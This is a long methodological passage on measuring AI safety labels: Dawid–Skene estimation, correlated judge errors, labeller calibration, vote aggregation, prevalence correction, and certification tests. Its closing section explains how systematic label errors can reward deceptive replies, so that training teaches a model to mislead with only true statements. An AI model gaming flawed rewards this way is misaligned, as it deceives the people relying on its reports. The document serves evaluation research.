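Good gold items are expensive, so teams sometimes estimate labellers' error rates from their labels alone. The standard method comes from Dawid and Skene, two statisticians who published it in 1979. It needs several labellers to label the same outputs, and works by alternating between two guesses, one about which outputs are unsafe and one about how accurate each labeller is:

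1. Give each output a starting probability of being unsafe, such as the share of labellers who flagged it.
2. Use these probabilities to estimate the prevalence and each labeller's sensitivity and specificity. An output with a probability of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of an unsafe output and 0.3 of a safe one.
3. Use the new rates to recalculate the probability that each output is unsafe.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

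Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. For each output, calculate

*U* = prevalence × the probability of each labeller's label if the output is unsafe, all multiplied together

*V* = (1 − prevalence) × the probability of each labeller's label if the output is safe, all multiplied together

The probability that the output is unsafe is *U* / (*U* + *V*).

Suppose the current estimate of prevalence is 0.2. Labeller A has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.9, while B and C each have a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.95. If only A flags an output:

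*U* = 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0288

*V* = 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0722

The probability is 0.0288 / 0.1010, or about 29%. If only B and C flag it:

*U* = 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0072

*V* = 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0018

This gives 0.0072 / 0.0090, or 80%. B and C miss a lot, but they rarely raise false alarms, so it means a lot when both flag the same output. The full set of results is:

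| Who flags the output | Share of all outputs | Probability that it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 6.5% | 99.7% |
| A and one other | 9.4% | 92% |
| B and C | 0.9% | 80% |
| A only | 10.1% | 29% |
| B only or C only | 7.8% | 12% |
| nobody | 65.3% | 0.5% |

In this example, a majority vote would give the same labels. If half the outputs were unsafe, the labels would differ, because an output flagged only by A would have a 61% chance of being unsafe.

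The next round of step 2 uses these probabilities to update the labellers' rates. An output that only A flags counts as 0.29 of a correct flag and 0.71 of a false alarm for A, and as 0.29 of a miss for each of B and C.

Labels alone can be enough to estimate how accurate each labeller is. With three labellers, an output can get eight combinations of labels. Their shares must add up to 100%, so there are seven independent figures and seven unknowns to estimate (the prevalence, three sensitivities and three specificities). With two labellers, there are only three figures for five unknowns, which isn't enough. The method also has to assume that labellers are mostly better than chance, since the labels would fit equally well if everyone had "safe" and "unsafe" the wrong way round.

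### When labellers share a misunderstanding

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that labellers' mistakes are independent, given whether an output is truly unsafe. This assumption fails when labellers share a misunderstanding.

Suppose B and C both wrongly flag translations of hateful text, and these are the only safe outputs that either of them flags. Each still has a specificity of 0.95, but their false alarms now always coincide, so the chance that both flag a safe output is 0.05 instead of 0.05 × 0.05. When B and C flag an output that A passes, *V* becomes 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.036, and the probability that the output is unsafe falls from 80% to 17%.

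The Dawid–Skene method doesn't account for the shared mistake, so it treats the agreement between B and C as evidence that both are right. With enough labels from these three people, it would estimate a specificity of 100% for B and C and reduce the estimated sensitivity of A, the only labeller who understands translations, from 90% to about 75%. It would then classify as unsafe every output that B and C flagged.

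Language models often make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority choice of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, compared with an expected number below one if their errors had been independent. When the models were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% under independence. In about half of the mistakes on the 51 items, the model wrongly chose "contradiction", which suggests that the models shared a looser idea of contradiction than the people had.

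The Dawid–Skene method was right on 70.7% of these items, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote. On three other datasets, the two were within a percentage point. Some of the models' errors may be defensible, because at least 80% of the people agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 items. However, the models' errors were correlated even on those 179. None of this was safety labelling, though the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* also shared errors.

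More labels from the same models won't show whether those models are accurate or are making the same mistakes. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) points out that models share training data and methods, so their errors may be related in any number of ways. Without assuming that the errors are independent, a team can only calculate a range for the prevalence of the category. To get a useful range, it needs outside evidence of the labellers' accuracy, usually from gold items, whose correct labels are already known.

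The method is still useful for finding a labeller whose errors are unusual, as long as the team investigates a low score before acting on it. The labeller may be careless, or may be the only one who read the guideline properly. Gold labels for a few of the outputs where they disagree with everyone else would help show which is true.

### Inferring the rule a labeller follows

Error rates show how often a labeller is wrong, but not what rule they are using. Asking them may not reveal it, because people can't always explain their own decisions accurately, and a model's stated reasoning may not be what produced its label. Oesterling and colleagues instead infer the rule from the labels.

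The researchers first listed concepts that might affect whether an output is safe. For BeaverTails, a public dataset of prompts and replies, GPT-4o extracted the safety-related words and phrases from each text. Merging similar ones, such as bullets and gunpowder into "ammunition", left 483 concepts. Software then marked which concepts appeared in each text, usually about ten. Next, the researchers fitted a simple model to each labeller's labels. One version gives each concept a weight and classifies an output as unsafe if the weights of the concepts present total more than a threshold. The other is a list of rules, each a combination of concepts, and classifies an output as unsafe if any rule applies.

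On BeaverTails, where the labellers were five language models, the weighted version predicted 73% to 82% of each model's labels on new replies about drugs and weapons. The list of rules predicted 71% to 83%, but it identified only 47% of the replies that Qwen3-4B had called unsafe. Both versions predicted the dataset's original human labels better, at 90% and 91%. Oesterling and colleagues suggest that the human labels may be more consistent than any one model's.

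To check that the method finds real differences, GPT-4o was used to create two labellers with known rules, one told to treat weapons as safe and the other told to treat drugs as safe. The concepts that appeared only in the first labeller's inferred rule were all about drugs, and those that appeared only in the second's were all about weapons. This is encouraging, but the test was easy because each labeller ignored a whole topic, and most misreadings of a guideline are narrower.

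They also tested whether the labels depended on the features named in the inferred rules. For example, if a reply was unsafe under a rule because it named a particular chemical, they had GPT-4o remove the name and showed the labeller the edited reply. For most of the edited replies, the labeller gave the label that the rule predicted.

The BeaverTails experiments mainly show that the method works, since there was no detailed guideline for the models to misread. In DICES, the method identified human raters who had misunderstood the task and were judging the user instead of the chatbot. It also found raters who marked a reply unsafe when the chatbot asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had called these replies safe, but the instructions didn't clearly cover them, and such a question can encourage a user to continue.

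The method can only find rules that its concepts can express. For example, it records that a reply mentions a slur, but may not record that the reply quotes the slur to condemn it. The method also assumes that nothing in a text can make the text safer. This assumption keeps the rules simple, but the method then can't directly represent a labeller who excuses anything presented as fiction, which is a plausible and dangerous misreading of the category.

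An inferred rule is a guess that the team can test with matched pairs. If a rater seems to object to follow-up questions, the team can show them the same reply with and without one. If the label changes, the team has found the rater's rule and can decide whether to correct the rater or the guideline.

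## Training and calibrating labellers

Once a team finds that a labeller is following the wrong rule, it has to teach the right one. Training teaches each labeller the guideline, and calibration sessions get a group of labellers to read it the same way. A full programme combines the two in this order:

1. Labellers study the guideline.
2. They review examples that come with the correct label and the reason for it. Some of these should be boundary cases.
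3. They label a pilot set alone and note their reasons on the hard items.
4. They discuss the items they disagreed on.
5. The person responsible for the category settles those items and revises the guideline.
6. The labellers label new items that nobody has discussed. Anyone who does badly goes back to the examples.
7. During the real work, the team keeps checking labellers with gold items and hidden repeats.

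The items in step 6 have to be new because anyone can repeat the agreed answers to the pilot set.

### Three programmes and their thresholds

*SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) had people check a benchmark of AI tutors. An unsafe tutor might solve a student's equation instead of prompting the student to test their own answer. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had people label each sentence of a model's reasoning with one of 16 labels, such as one for reasoning that leads the model away from a refusal. *Chinese Harm-Bench* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) sorted posts from a Chinese social platform into categories such as fraud and gambling.

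| Programme | Labellers | Practice | Condition for starting | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazra and colleagues | 6 undergraduates, 3 doctoral students, 24 crowd workers | 15 or 30 items, then a discussion | at least 80% agreement with gold labels | 0.82, 0.74 and 0.69 |
| Kakkar and colleagues | 8 of 12 candidates | a screening test | a score above 60% | 0.74 and 0.80 |
| Liu and colleagues | 3 professionals | three rounds of 100 samples per category, each with a discussion | "sufficient agreement" | not reported |

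The tutoring programme follows the steps most closely. Its guideline defined 11 categories of harm, and labellers saw three examples of each, with explanations: one clearly safe, one clearly unsafe and one borderline. The students then labelled 30 items alone, and the crowd workers labelled 15.

The 80% threshold is weaker than it looks because a crowd worker could pass with 12 of 15 items correct, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 55% to 93%. With only one or two items per category, a worker who misread two whole categories would lose about three items and still pass. The threshold also applied to the pilot set, so it doesn't show whether labellers learned anything from the discussion. Labellers also took a quiz on ten separate items, which 24 of 33 crowd workers passed. Hazra and colleagues list this quiz before the calibration, but it would have served as a retest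 if it had come afterwards.

After adjusting for guessing, the 60% threshold in *HarmThoughts* is almost as demanding as an 80% threshold on a yes-or-no quiz. The *HarmThoughts* test had 16 possible labels, so guessing would score about 6%, compared with 50% on a yes-or-no quiz. Reaching 60% therefore takes 57% of the possible improvement over guessing, and reaching 80% on the quiz takes 60%.

The weakness of that test is that candidates labelled isolated sentences, so they couldn't know the right label when it depended on what came next. For example, "This activity is illegal" counts as acknowledging a risk if the model then refuses, but as an empty disclaimer if it then gives harmful instructions.

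Kakkar and colleagues measured agreement properly, before the labellers discussed any sentences. Two groups of four people independently labelled 691 sentences between them, with kappas of 0.74 and 0.80. Everyone then reviewed the disagreements together and refined the definitions. But a model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, used these to label the full dataset, so the kappas don't measure how well people apply the refined definitions.

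The Chinese programme gave its labellers the most practice. Each person labelled 600 samples per round across six categories, and if the samples were new each time, the later rounds served as retests. After that, each person handled two categories alone, and nobody labelled the same items a second time. If a labeller had started to interpret a category differently from the agreed meaning, there would have been no second set of labels to compare against.

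### What training itself achieves

None of these programmes compared its labellers with an untrained group, so we can't tell from their kappas how much the training helped. Some of the agreement could come from selection, because a team that rejects the worst third of its candidates will end up with better labellers even if the training has no effect.

The broadest evidence is a meta-analysis by Bayerl and Paul (2011), *What Determines Inter-Coder Agreement in Manual Annotations?*. It pooled 346 agreement figures from 96 studies in which people had labelled word meanings, intonation or speech sounds. It linked seven factors to the level of agreement, including whether annotators had been trained, how intensive the training was, the number of categories and the number of annotators. Because the meta-analysis compared different projects, the link with training may reflect other differences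 between teams, such as better guidelines or more careful hiring. It also measured percentage agreement, not accuracy.

In the tutoring study, doctoral students and crowd workers answered nearly the same question. The students reached a kappa of 0.74 and the crowd workers 0.69. The students had twice as many pilot items, a fuller guideline and teaching experience, and any of these three differences could account for such a small gap.

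A project outside AI safety shows how easily the effects of other changes can be mistaken for effects of training. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026), three linguistics students looked for unstated premises and conclusions in tweets about COVID-19 and immigration. They labelled four sets of 36 to 40 tweets and met after each one. Their agreement on whether a tweet contained an unstated premise or conclusion, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.018 on the first set, barely better than chance, and 0.454 on the third.

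The students had practised, but the task had also changed. From the second set on, they had to write out each argument as premises and a conclusion. Before the third set, Pastor and Oostdijk listed the subtopics of COVID-19 and immigration that an implicit claim had to concern. Agreement rose most sharply after that change, which meant the students no longer had to decide whether vaguer political hints counted. Each set also contained different tweets. Separating these effects would have required some new students to label the third set under the narrower rules without the earlier practice. If their agreement had also reached about 0.45, the rules would explain most of the increase.

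Calibration can also fail to produce agreement, as it did with the psychiatrists who rated mental-health replies.

### Telling learning from conformity

If training raises agreement, labellers may have learned the category or only what their colleagues tend to say. In *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for African languages, three native speakers labelled the items in each language. Where agreement was low, the team told the labellers so and asked them to review their own work, without saying which items were in dispute. Agreement on the safe-or-unsafe label then rose to near-perfect.

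Withholding the disputed items was a sensible precaution because it kept labellers from simply switching to a colleague's answer. Some of the rise in agreement may come from labellers correcting their own slips. But a labeller who hears that the group disagrees may also abandon an unusual judgement that was right, which would also raise agreement.

Suppose two labellers are each right on 70% of boundary cases and make their errors independently. After a calibration session, they agree much more often on new boundary cases. The table shows two ways this could happen:

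| | Accuracy of each labeller | Agreement | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the session | 70% | 58% | 9% |
| After, if they learned the rule | 90% | 82% | 1% |
| After, if they only converged | 70% | 82% | 21% |

Agreement is the same in the last two rows. But if the labellers only converged, the share of cases that both get wrong has more than doubled, and comparing their labels will no longer reveal those errors.

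Only accuracy on unseen boundary cases can show whether a calibration discussion has improved labellers' judgement. The reference labels have to be independent of the discussion, so the person responsible for the category should settle them beforehand and keep them from the labellers. The team can split the cases in half and have each labeller label one half before the session and the other half after it. Varying which half labellers get first prevents an easier half from looking like progress. If some labellers complete both halves before their own session, the change in their accuracy shows how much people improve through practice alone.

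Checking whether training has improved a labeller's accuracy takes more items than a typical quiz contains. If a labeller's true accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, a test with 50 cases before training and 50 after would show a statistically significant gain only about seven times in ten.

Labellers should also be free to keep disagreeing. *AgentBoundary* (2026), a test of AI agents that use tools, gave its labellers shared training, a manual and calibration examples. It later corrected formatting errors in their work but did not overwrite labels to force agreement.

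### Drift and fatigue

A labeller who passes every test can still start to judge content differently during the work. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, reports an experiment in which people became significantly less likely to call a post hateful or offensive as they labelled more posts. The effect was small and could come from fatigue or from getting used to the material.

Even a small drift matters when the order of the work isn't random. If labellers finish one model's replies before starting on another's, the second model will look slightly safer than it is. Shuffling the replies separately for each labeller spreads the drift evenly across the models. Labellers will still miss violations, so a team also needs to compare their labels on gold items from early and late in the work.

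Fatigue can come in bursts. Pastor and Oostdijk found that one of their three students sometimes produced good work and then wrote off-topic or badly formed arguments for several tweets in a row, especially towards the end of a set. They excluded this student from the final project. The problem did not show up in the agreement figures, however. When alpha fell to 0.310 on the fourth set, this student's labels still agreed well with another's (kappa 0.746), so most of the disagreement in that set must have involved the third student. Asking labellers for occasional written reasons can therefore catch problems that comparing labels would miss.

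*Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026) describes a fuller monitoring system, for a dataset of comments about Bangladesh's July Uprising. All 14 annotators reached the minimum kappa of 0.65 required to start. Gold items then made up 2% of their work. The team paused anyone who fell below the threshold, retrained them on the kind of comment they were getting wrong, and made them qualify again. It also reviewed the batches they had already labelled, which matters because the errors will have started before anyone noticed them.

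If only 2% of comments are gold items (comments with known correct labels), there are too few to monitor annotators well. An annotator has to label about 500 comments to see ten gold items, and ten are enough to detect only a severe drop in accuracy. Including more gold items in the first few days and near the end of long sessions would reveal problems sooner.

### Showing labellers a model's suggestion

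Teams often save time by having a model propose a label for a person to check. The risk is that the suggestion anchors the person's judgement, so the result only looks like an independent human label.

In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), also part of Beck's thesis, people checked figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from tables of company emissions. Some only had to flag wrong figures, while others also had to supply the right ones. The second group made fewer corrections, apparently because of the extra effort. They let more errors through but also changed fewer correct figures.

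This effect should be smaller when the only labels are safe and unsafe, because rejecting the suggested label means choosing the other. It could matter more when the labeller has to choose among 16 categories or write a justification. A team could have one person flag errors and another fix them.

People who were more negative about AI were more accurate overall because they missed fewer of its errors, though they also changed more correct figures. More than half the participants skipped the survey about their attitudes, so this result may not hold for them. Whether the first suggestions were good or bad made no difference to how people treated later ones.

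*Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) reports a more reassuring result, in which students rejected many suggestions from a model trained on expert labels. The paper takes this as a sign that they weren't very prone to accept the model's mistakes. But many of those mistakes were easy to spot because particular words had triggered them. A plausible suggestion on a borderline case would be harder to reject.

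In *HarmTrace*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people label whom a harmful meme attacks and where the target appears. Three models each proposed an answer, and the labellers saw the proposals in random order without the models' names. This prevents labellers from trusting a favourite model, but it doesn't protect against a mistake that all three models make.

Li and colleagues had people label 200 memes without any suggestions. The labels these people gave agreed with the final labels at an average of 0.827 across four measures. Pairs of labellers who had seen the suggestions agreed with each other at an average of 0.84 on the same measures. The suggestions therefore don't seem to have changed the labels much, though the effect on one of the four measures could be larger than the averages suggest.

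The safest arrangement is for labellers to record their own label before they see a suggested one. The team can then count how often they change their minds, and use gold items to check whether the changes are improvements. This saves less time than showing the suggestion first, so a team may want to do it only for boundary cases and a random sample of the rest.

### Training a model to label

A model can get the guideline and the explained examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on labelled items, is closer to practice with feedback. Kakkar and colleagues compared the two on their 16 labels, scoring each model by its F1 averaged over the labels:

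| Model | Definitions only | With examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.33 | 0.40 |

Examples in the prompt helped three of the four models, though the gain for Gemini 2.0 Flash is doubtful. With examples, it failed to return a usable label for 34% of the sentences, compared with under 1% without them. Kakkar and colleagues say such failures often happen because a model refuses to process harmful text. A model that refuses the most harmful third of the sentences could score better on the rest without labelling any better.

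Fine-tuning helped more. Llama 3.2 3B, a far smaller model, scored 0.64 after fine-tuning when tested on reasoning traces it hadn't seen in training. But Claude had produced nearly all the training and test labels, so the fine-tuned model may partly have learned to reproduce Claude's labelling, including its mistakes. A Gemini model that was right where Claude was wrong would be marked wrong. A fairer test would use unseen boundary cases that people had labelled independently of Claude.

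The test items also have to be separate from the items used to write the labelling rules. The annotators in *Chinese Harm-Bench* wrote a new rule whenever they found a violation that no existing rule covered, and the researchers later put these rules in the prompts of the models they tested. The benchmark is a random sample of the same posts the annotators used to write the rules, so the score of a model given those rules may not carry over to later posts.

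## Combining labels and correcting for errors

Even trained labellers make mistakes, so teams often collect several labels for each output and combine them. A team can also leave individual labels uncorrected and adjust the rates it calculates from them to account for the errors.

### What more labellers can fix

Suppose a labeller catches 70% of deceptive outputs. If three such labellers make their errors independently, the chance that at least two of them flag a deceptive output is:

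0.70³ + 3 × 0.70² × 0.30 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If five labellers each catch 70% of deceptive reports and their errors are independent, a majority vote catches about 83.7%. But if every labeller misses the same 30%, for example because they all pass any report that contains only true statements, a majority vote catches only 70%, however many labellers there are.

Adding labellers to a majority vote can make it miss more deceptive outputs. Suppose every labeller catches the same half of the deceptive outputs and has an independent 40% chance of catching each of the others. Each labeller's sensitivity is then 70%. A majority vote of three catches only 35% of the harder half, so its overall sensitivity is 68%, and with five labellers it falls to 66%. Voting helps only on outputs that each labeller is more likely to get right than wrong.

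Kohli estimated how many independent votes a panel of model judges is worth. With *k* judges and an average correlation *r* between their errors, the number is:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

In Kohli's main dataset, *r* was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than about 2.6. The panel was right 72% of the time, compared with the 94% he predicted for independent judges. On all three datasets of sentence pairs, the best single judge roughly matched the panel or beat it, by as much as 6.5 percentage points. Kohli picked the best judge using the same items he tested it on, which overstates its accuracy a little, but probably not by as much as 6.5 points. A team should therefore test a single good judge before paying for a panel.

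### Ways to combine labels

The next table shows how the choice of rule affects the labels given to 1,000 outputs, 50 of which are deceptive. The labellers each have a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.94, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Deceptive outputs caught (of 50) | Honest outputs wrongly flagged (of 950) |
|---|---|---|
| One labeller decides | 35 | 57 |
| Majority of three | 39 | 10 |
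| Flag if any of the three flags | 49 | 161 |
| Specialist decides when the three disagree | 49 | 0 |

**Majority vote** is simple and needs no gold items. Here it removes most of the false alarms but few of the misses. A team that cares more about misses can flag an output on a single vote, as in the third row. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) suggests where model votes can replace human ones. In its benchmark of election-related posts, the majority vote of models matched that of crowd workers well on clearly defined categories, but less well on satire.

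A **weighted vote** gives more accurate labellers more influence. According to *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025), the best weights for a yes-or-no label are the log odds of being right, ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)) for a labeller with accuracy *a*. A labeller who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, so one 90% labeller outvotes two 70% labellers. When everyone is equally accurate, a plain majority is best. In simulations for *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026), learned weights beat a plain majority when judges varied in quality and made independent errors. But weighting can't do much about shared errors. It closed at most 11% of the gap between Kohli's panel and independent judges, even when he used the correct answers to set the weights. Weights estimated from the labels alone, as in the Dawid–Skene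 method, can also give a low weight to the only labeller who understands a category.

**Adjudication** suits disputes that the guideline can settle, because someone reads the output and the labellers' reasons instead of counting votes. It also shows where the guideline needs revision. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which introduces a guard classifier, adjudicated disputed labels in public benchmarks and reports the classifier's scores before and after the corrections. It calls the corrected scores a conservative lower bound, but whether they are depends on which labels were reviewed. If adjudicators look only at outputs where the classifier and the benchmark disagree, the classifier's score can rise but not fall, because nobody finds the outputs that both got wrong.

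**Escalation** to a specialist is worthwhile when a decision needs expert knowledge or a mistake could be serious. In the table, the specialist reviews 192 of the 1,000 outputs and is assumed to be always right. The results would be much worse if the three labellers shared a misunderstanding, because outputs that all of them miss never reach the specialist. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items. Sending the other 681 to a perfect specialist would fix 251 of the panel's 280 errors, but leave 29 on which every judge chose the same wrong answer. A team should therefore also send the specialist a random sample of unanimous labels.

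**Keeping the full distribution** means recording that, say, three of five labellers flagged an output. This suits the disagreements about values and unsettled rules described earlier. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that taking majority labels raised Krippendorff's alpha between people and models by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but warned that a majority can override a defensible minority reading. A team that keeps the distribution can also set a lower threshold for a filter than for an evaluation, or train a model to predict the share of people who would object.

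### Correcting a measured rate

A team often needs the overall rate of deception more than it needs every label to be right. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen showed how to correct such a rate in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which was about tests for disease. Their method starts from the formula given earlier for the flagged share. Collecting the terms that contain prevalence turns it into:

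flagged share = (1 − specificity) + prevalence × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Solving for prevalence gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The labeller in the first section's example flagged 9.7% of outputs, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.94. The corrected rate is 0.037 / 0.74, or 5%, which is the true prevalence.

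The corrected rate depends heavily on the specificity. If the specificity were 0.92, the same 9.7% would give 0.017 / 0.72, or about 2.4%. At 0.90, the corrected rate would be slightly below zero, because a labeller with that specificity should flag about 10% of outputs even if none were deceptive.

Impossible results like this occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to rates of invented recommendations. For one catalogue, specificity was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected accuracies were above 100%. For 28 of them, the whole confidence interval was above 100%, even though it allowed for sampling error in the judge's error rates. This suggests that the error rates didn't apply to the outputs being scored.

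*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the team in the example measured these on 100 deceptive and 100 honest outputs. Even if the labeller then labelled millions of outputs, the 95% interval for prevalence would run from 0 to about 10%. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, so the team would do better to check more honest outputs. With 100 deceptive and 1,000 honest outputs, the interval narrows to between 3% and 7%.

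But if people labelled 1,100 randomly chosen outputs, the interval would run from about 4% to 6%. For a rare category and a labeller of this quality, the corrected rate can be less precise than an estimate made directly from the same number of human labels.

### Where to measure the error rates

The correction works only if the labeller's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the test set as on the outputs being scored. The prevalence can differ, so a team can use a test set that is half deceptive to correct a rate measured on ordinary traffic. Lee and colleagues point out that several other correction methods don't have this advantage. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found in simulations that when prevalence shifted, the Rogan–Gladen estimates stayed nearly unbiased, while the paper's own method, which was otherwise more precise, was off by up to 14 percentage points.

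A judge's error rates often change with the model being judged. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* compared two models on biology questions, where Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, and its raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. A team comparing two models should therefore measure the judge's error rates separately on each.

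The checked outputs must also include some that the labeller didn't flag. Walter, in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity*, notes that medical researchers usually confirm only positive results. Safety teams are tempted to do the same because they want to act on the flags. If the team in the example checks all 97 flagged outputs, it will find 40 deceptive ones and learn the labeller's precision. It won't learn that the labeller missed 10 others among the 903 unflagged outputs, so it can't calculate sensitivity. Even if the team also reviews 100 unflagged outputs at random, it has about a 31% chance of finding none of the 10.

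### Certifying that a model is safe enough

A developer may only need to show that a model's failure rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for this that combines a small set of human labels with a much larger set of labels from a model judge. The test assumes that the human labels are correct, that both sets are random samples of the same kind of output, and that the judge is more likely to flag a failure than an acceptable output.

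The developer first measures the judge's error rates on outputs that people labelled. It then converts the limit on failures into a limit on flags, using the same relation as the Rogan–Gladen correction. Finally, it lowers the limit on flags to allow for uncertainty in the measurements. The model passes if the judge's flags fall below this lowered limit.

Suppose a developer wants to show that fewer than 10% of a model's outputs are deceptive, using the labeller from the running example as the judge. At a true rate of 10%, the judge would flag 13.4% of outputs. If the error rates are estimated from 100 deceptive and 100 honest outputs and the judge labels 10,000 more, the safety margin lowers the limit on the share flagged to about 9.8%. The judge would flag about 9.7% of outputs from a model that is deceptive 5% of the time, so that model would pass only about half the time. It would pass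 a standard test based on human labels for 200 randomly chosen outputs more than 85% of the time.

Feng and colleagues derive a formula for when adding the judge improves on human labels alone. If the true failure rate is 5% and the limit is only slightly higher, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 needs a specificity of about 0.98 to help. Better judges make the test more likely to pass a safe model.

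The experiments covered simulated data, two datasets of toxic comments, and replies from Alpaca-7B in a safety dataset. The test kept the chance of passing an unsafe model to about 5%. It did better than human-only testing when the judge was reliable, but worse in some other cases. Prediction-powered inference, a family of methods that adjusts the average of the judge's labels using the human labels, usually did better than the test. Every practical method did worse than a version of the test that was given the judge's true error rates, so part of the gap comes from estimating those rates.

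Feng and colleagues say in their abstract that the limit on the chance of wrongly passing a model holds for finite samples, but their theorem allows an extra error that shrinks only as the samples grow. They acknowledge that their approximations may fail when the human-labelled set is very small or failures are rare, which is common in safety testing. They also warn against choosing a judge and measuring its error rates on the same labels, because the chosen judge will look better than it is.

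### How many outputs people need to review

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses model labels to help estimate the average human label. A model rates all *N* outputs, and a person rates a random *n* of them. Kim predicts the human rating of every output from the model's rating, averages the predictions, and then corrects the average using the prediction errors on the outputs that people rated. Because Kim chose those outputs at random, with known probabilities, the estimate remains valid even if the model predicts badly, though it is less precise.

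The number of reviews depends on *R*², the share of the variation in human ratings that the model's ratings explain. Let *n\** be the number of human ratings the team would need without a model. Kim's formula is:

*N* / *n\** = 1 + (*N* / *n* − 1) × (1 − *R*²)

Suppose a team would need *n\** = 200 human ratings without model ratings, and *R*² is 0.70. With 2,000 model ratings it needs 65 human ratings, and with 400 it needs about 92. Adding more model ratings cannot reduce the number below *n\** × (1 − *R*²), which is 60 here.

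A team can further reduce the total number of human reviews by sampling more heavily from the kinds of outputs that the model predicts poorly. In one of Kim's examples, the model's predictions have an *R*² of 0.8 for half the outputs and 0.3 for the other half. The best plan takes 33 human reviews from the first half and 61 from the second, 94 in total. Sampling both halves at the same rate would take about 101 according to the formula, so the saving is modest. The largest saving Kim reports is 12.9%.

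These figures come from the formula, and Kim didn't test the design on real ratings. The formula also needs an estimate of *R*² from a pilot study. If the team that planned on 65 reviews had an *R*² of only 0.30, its result would be as precise as one from about 92 human ratings, not 200. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low *R*². The method assumes that human ratings are correct, so it can't fix a misunderstanding that the reviewers share.

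For rare categories, even a fairly good labeller may replace few human labels. The labeller in the running example has an *R*² of about 0.30, because most of its flags are false alarms. A team with 10,000 labels from this labeller would still need about 725 human labels to match the precision of 1,000 human labels alone. Kim's simplest version uses the model's rating as the predicted human rating, which in this example would be less precise than ignoring the labeller. The team should instead predict a 41% chance of deception for each flagged output and about 1% for each unflagged one, as the labeller's results imply.

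### How label errors affect training

Correcting a rate doesn't show which labels are wrong, so the errors remain if a team trains a model on the labels. Their effect depends on whether they are random or systematic. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic rewards, calls errors random if, among replies with the same true label, they don't depend on the prompt or the reply. Systematic errors depend on some property of the reply, such as its format or a keyword. A model can learn to trigger systematic errors by producing replies with that property, but it can't learn to trigger random ones.

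Suppose developers reward a model whenever the labeller in the running example passes its reply. If the errors are random, honest replies earn the reward 94% of the time and deceptive ones 20%. The difference is smaller than with perfect labels, but an honest reply is still more likely to earn the reward than any kind of deceptive reply. Now suppose the labeller's sensitivity is the same, but the 20% of deceptive replies it misses are all reports that mislead using only true statements. Those reports earn the reward every time, so training can teach the model to deceive in that way.

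Experiments on reinforcement learning mostly support this distinction. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) randomly corrupted up to 30% of rewards and found little loss in most settings. Tolerance varied widely. A Qwen model tolerated 70% wrong rewards in mathematics but got worse with 50% on graph problems. Systematic errors can do more damage than random ones at the same overall rate. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites controlled arithmetic experiments in which wrongly rewarding particular kinds of answer stopped models from improving further or caused their performance to collapse. The damage depended more on which answers were wrongly rewarded than on how many.

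The same contrast appears in ordinary training on labelled examples. In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025), an image classifier reached 61.65% accuracy on a 100-category dataset when the wrong labels were random, but 33.39% when they followed a pattern. Consistent errors do more damage because they all push the model in the same direction, whereas random errors partly cancel out.

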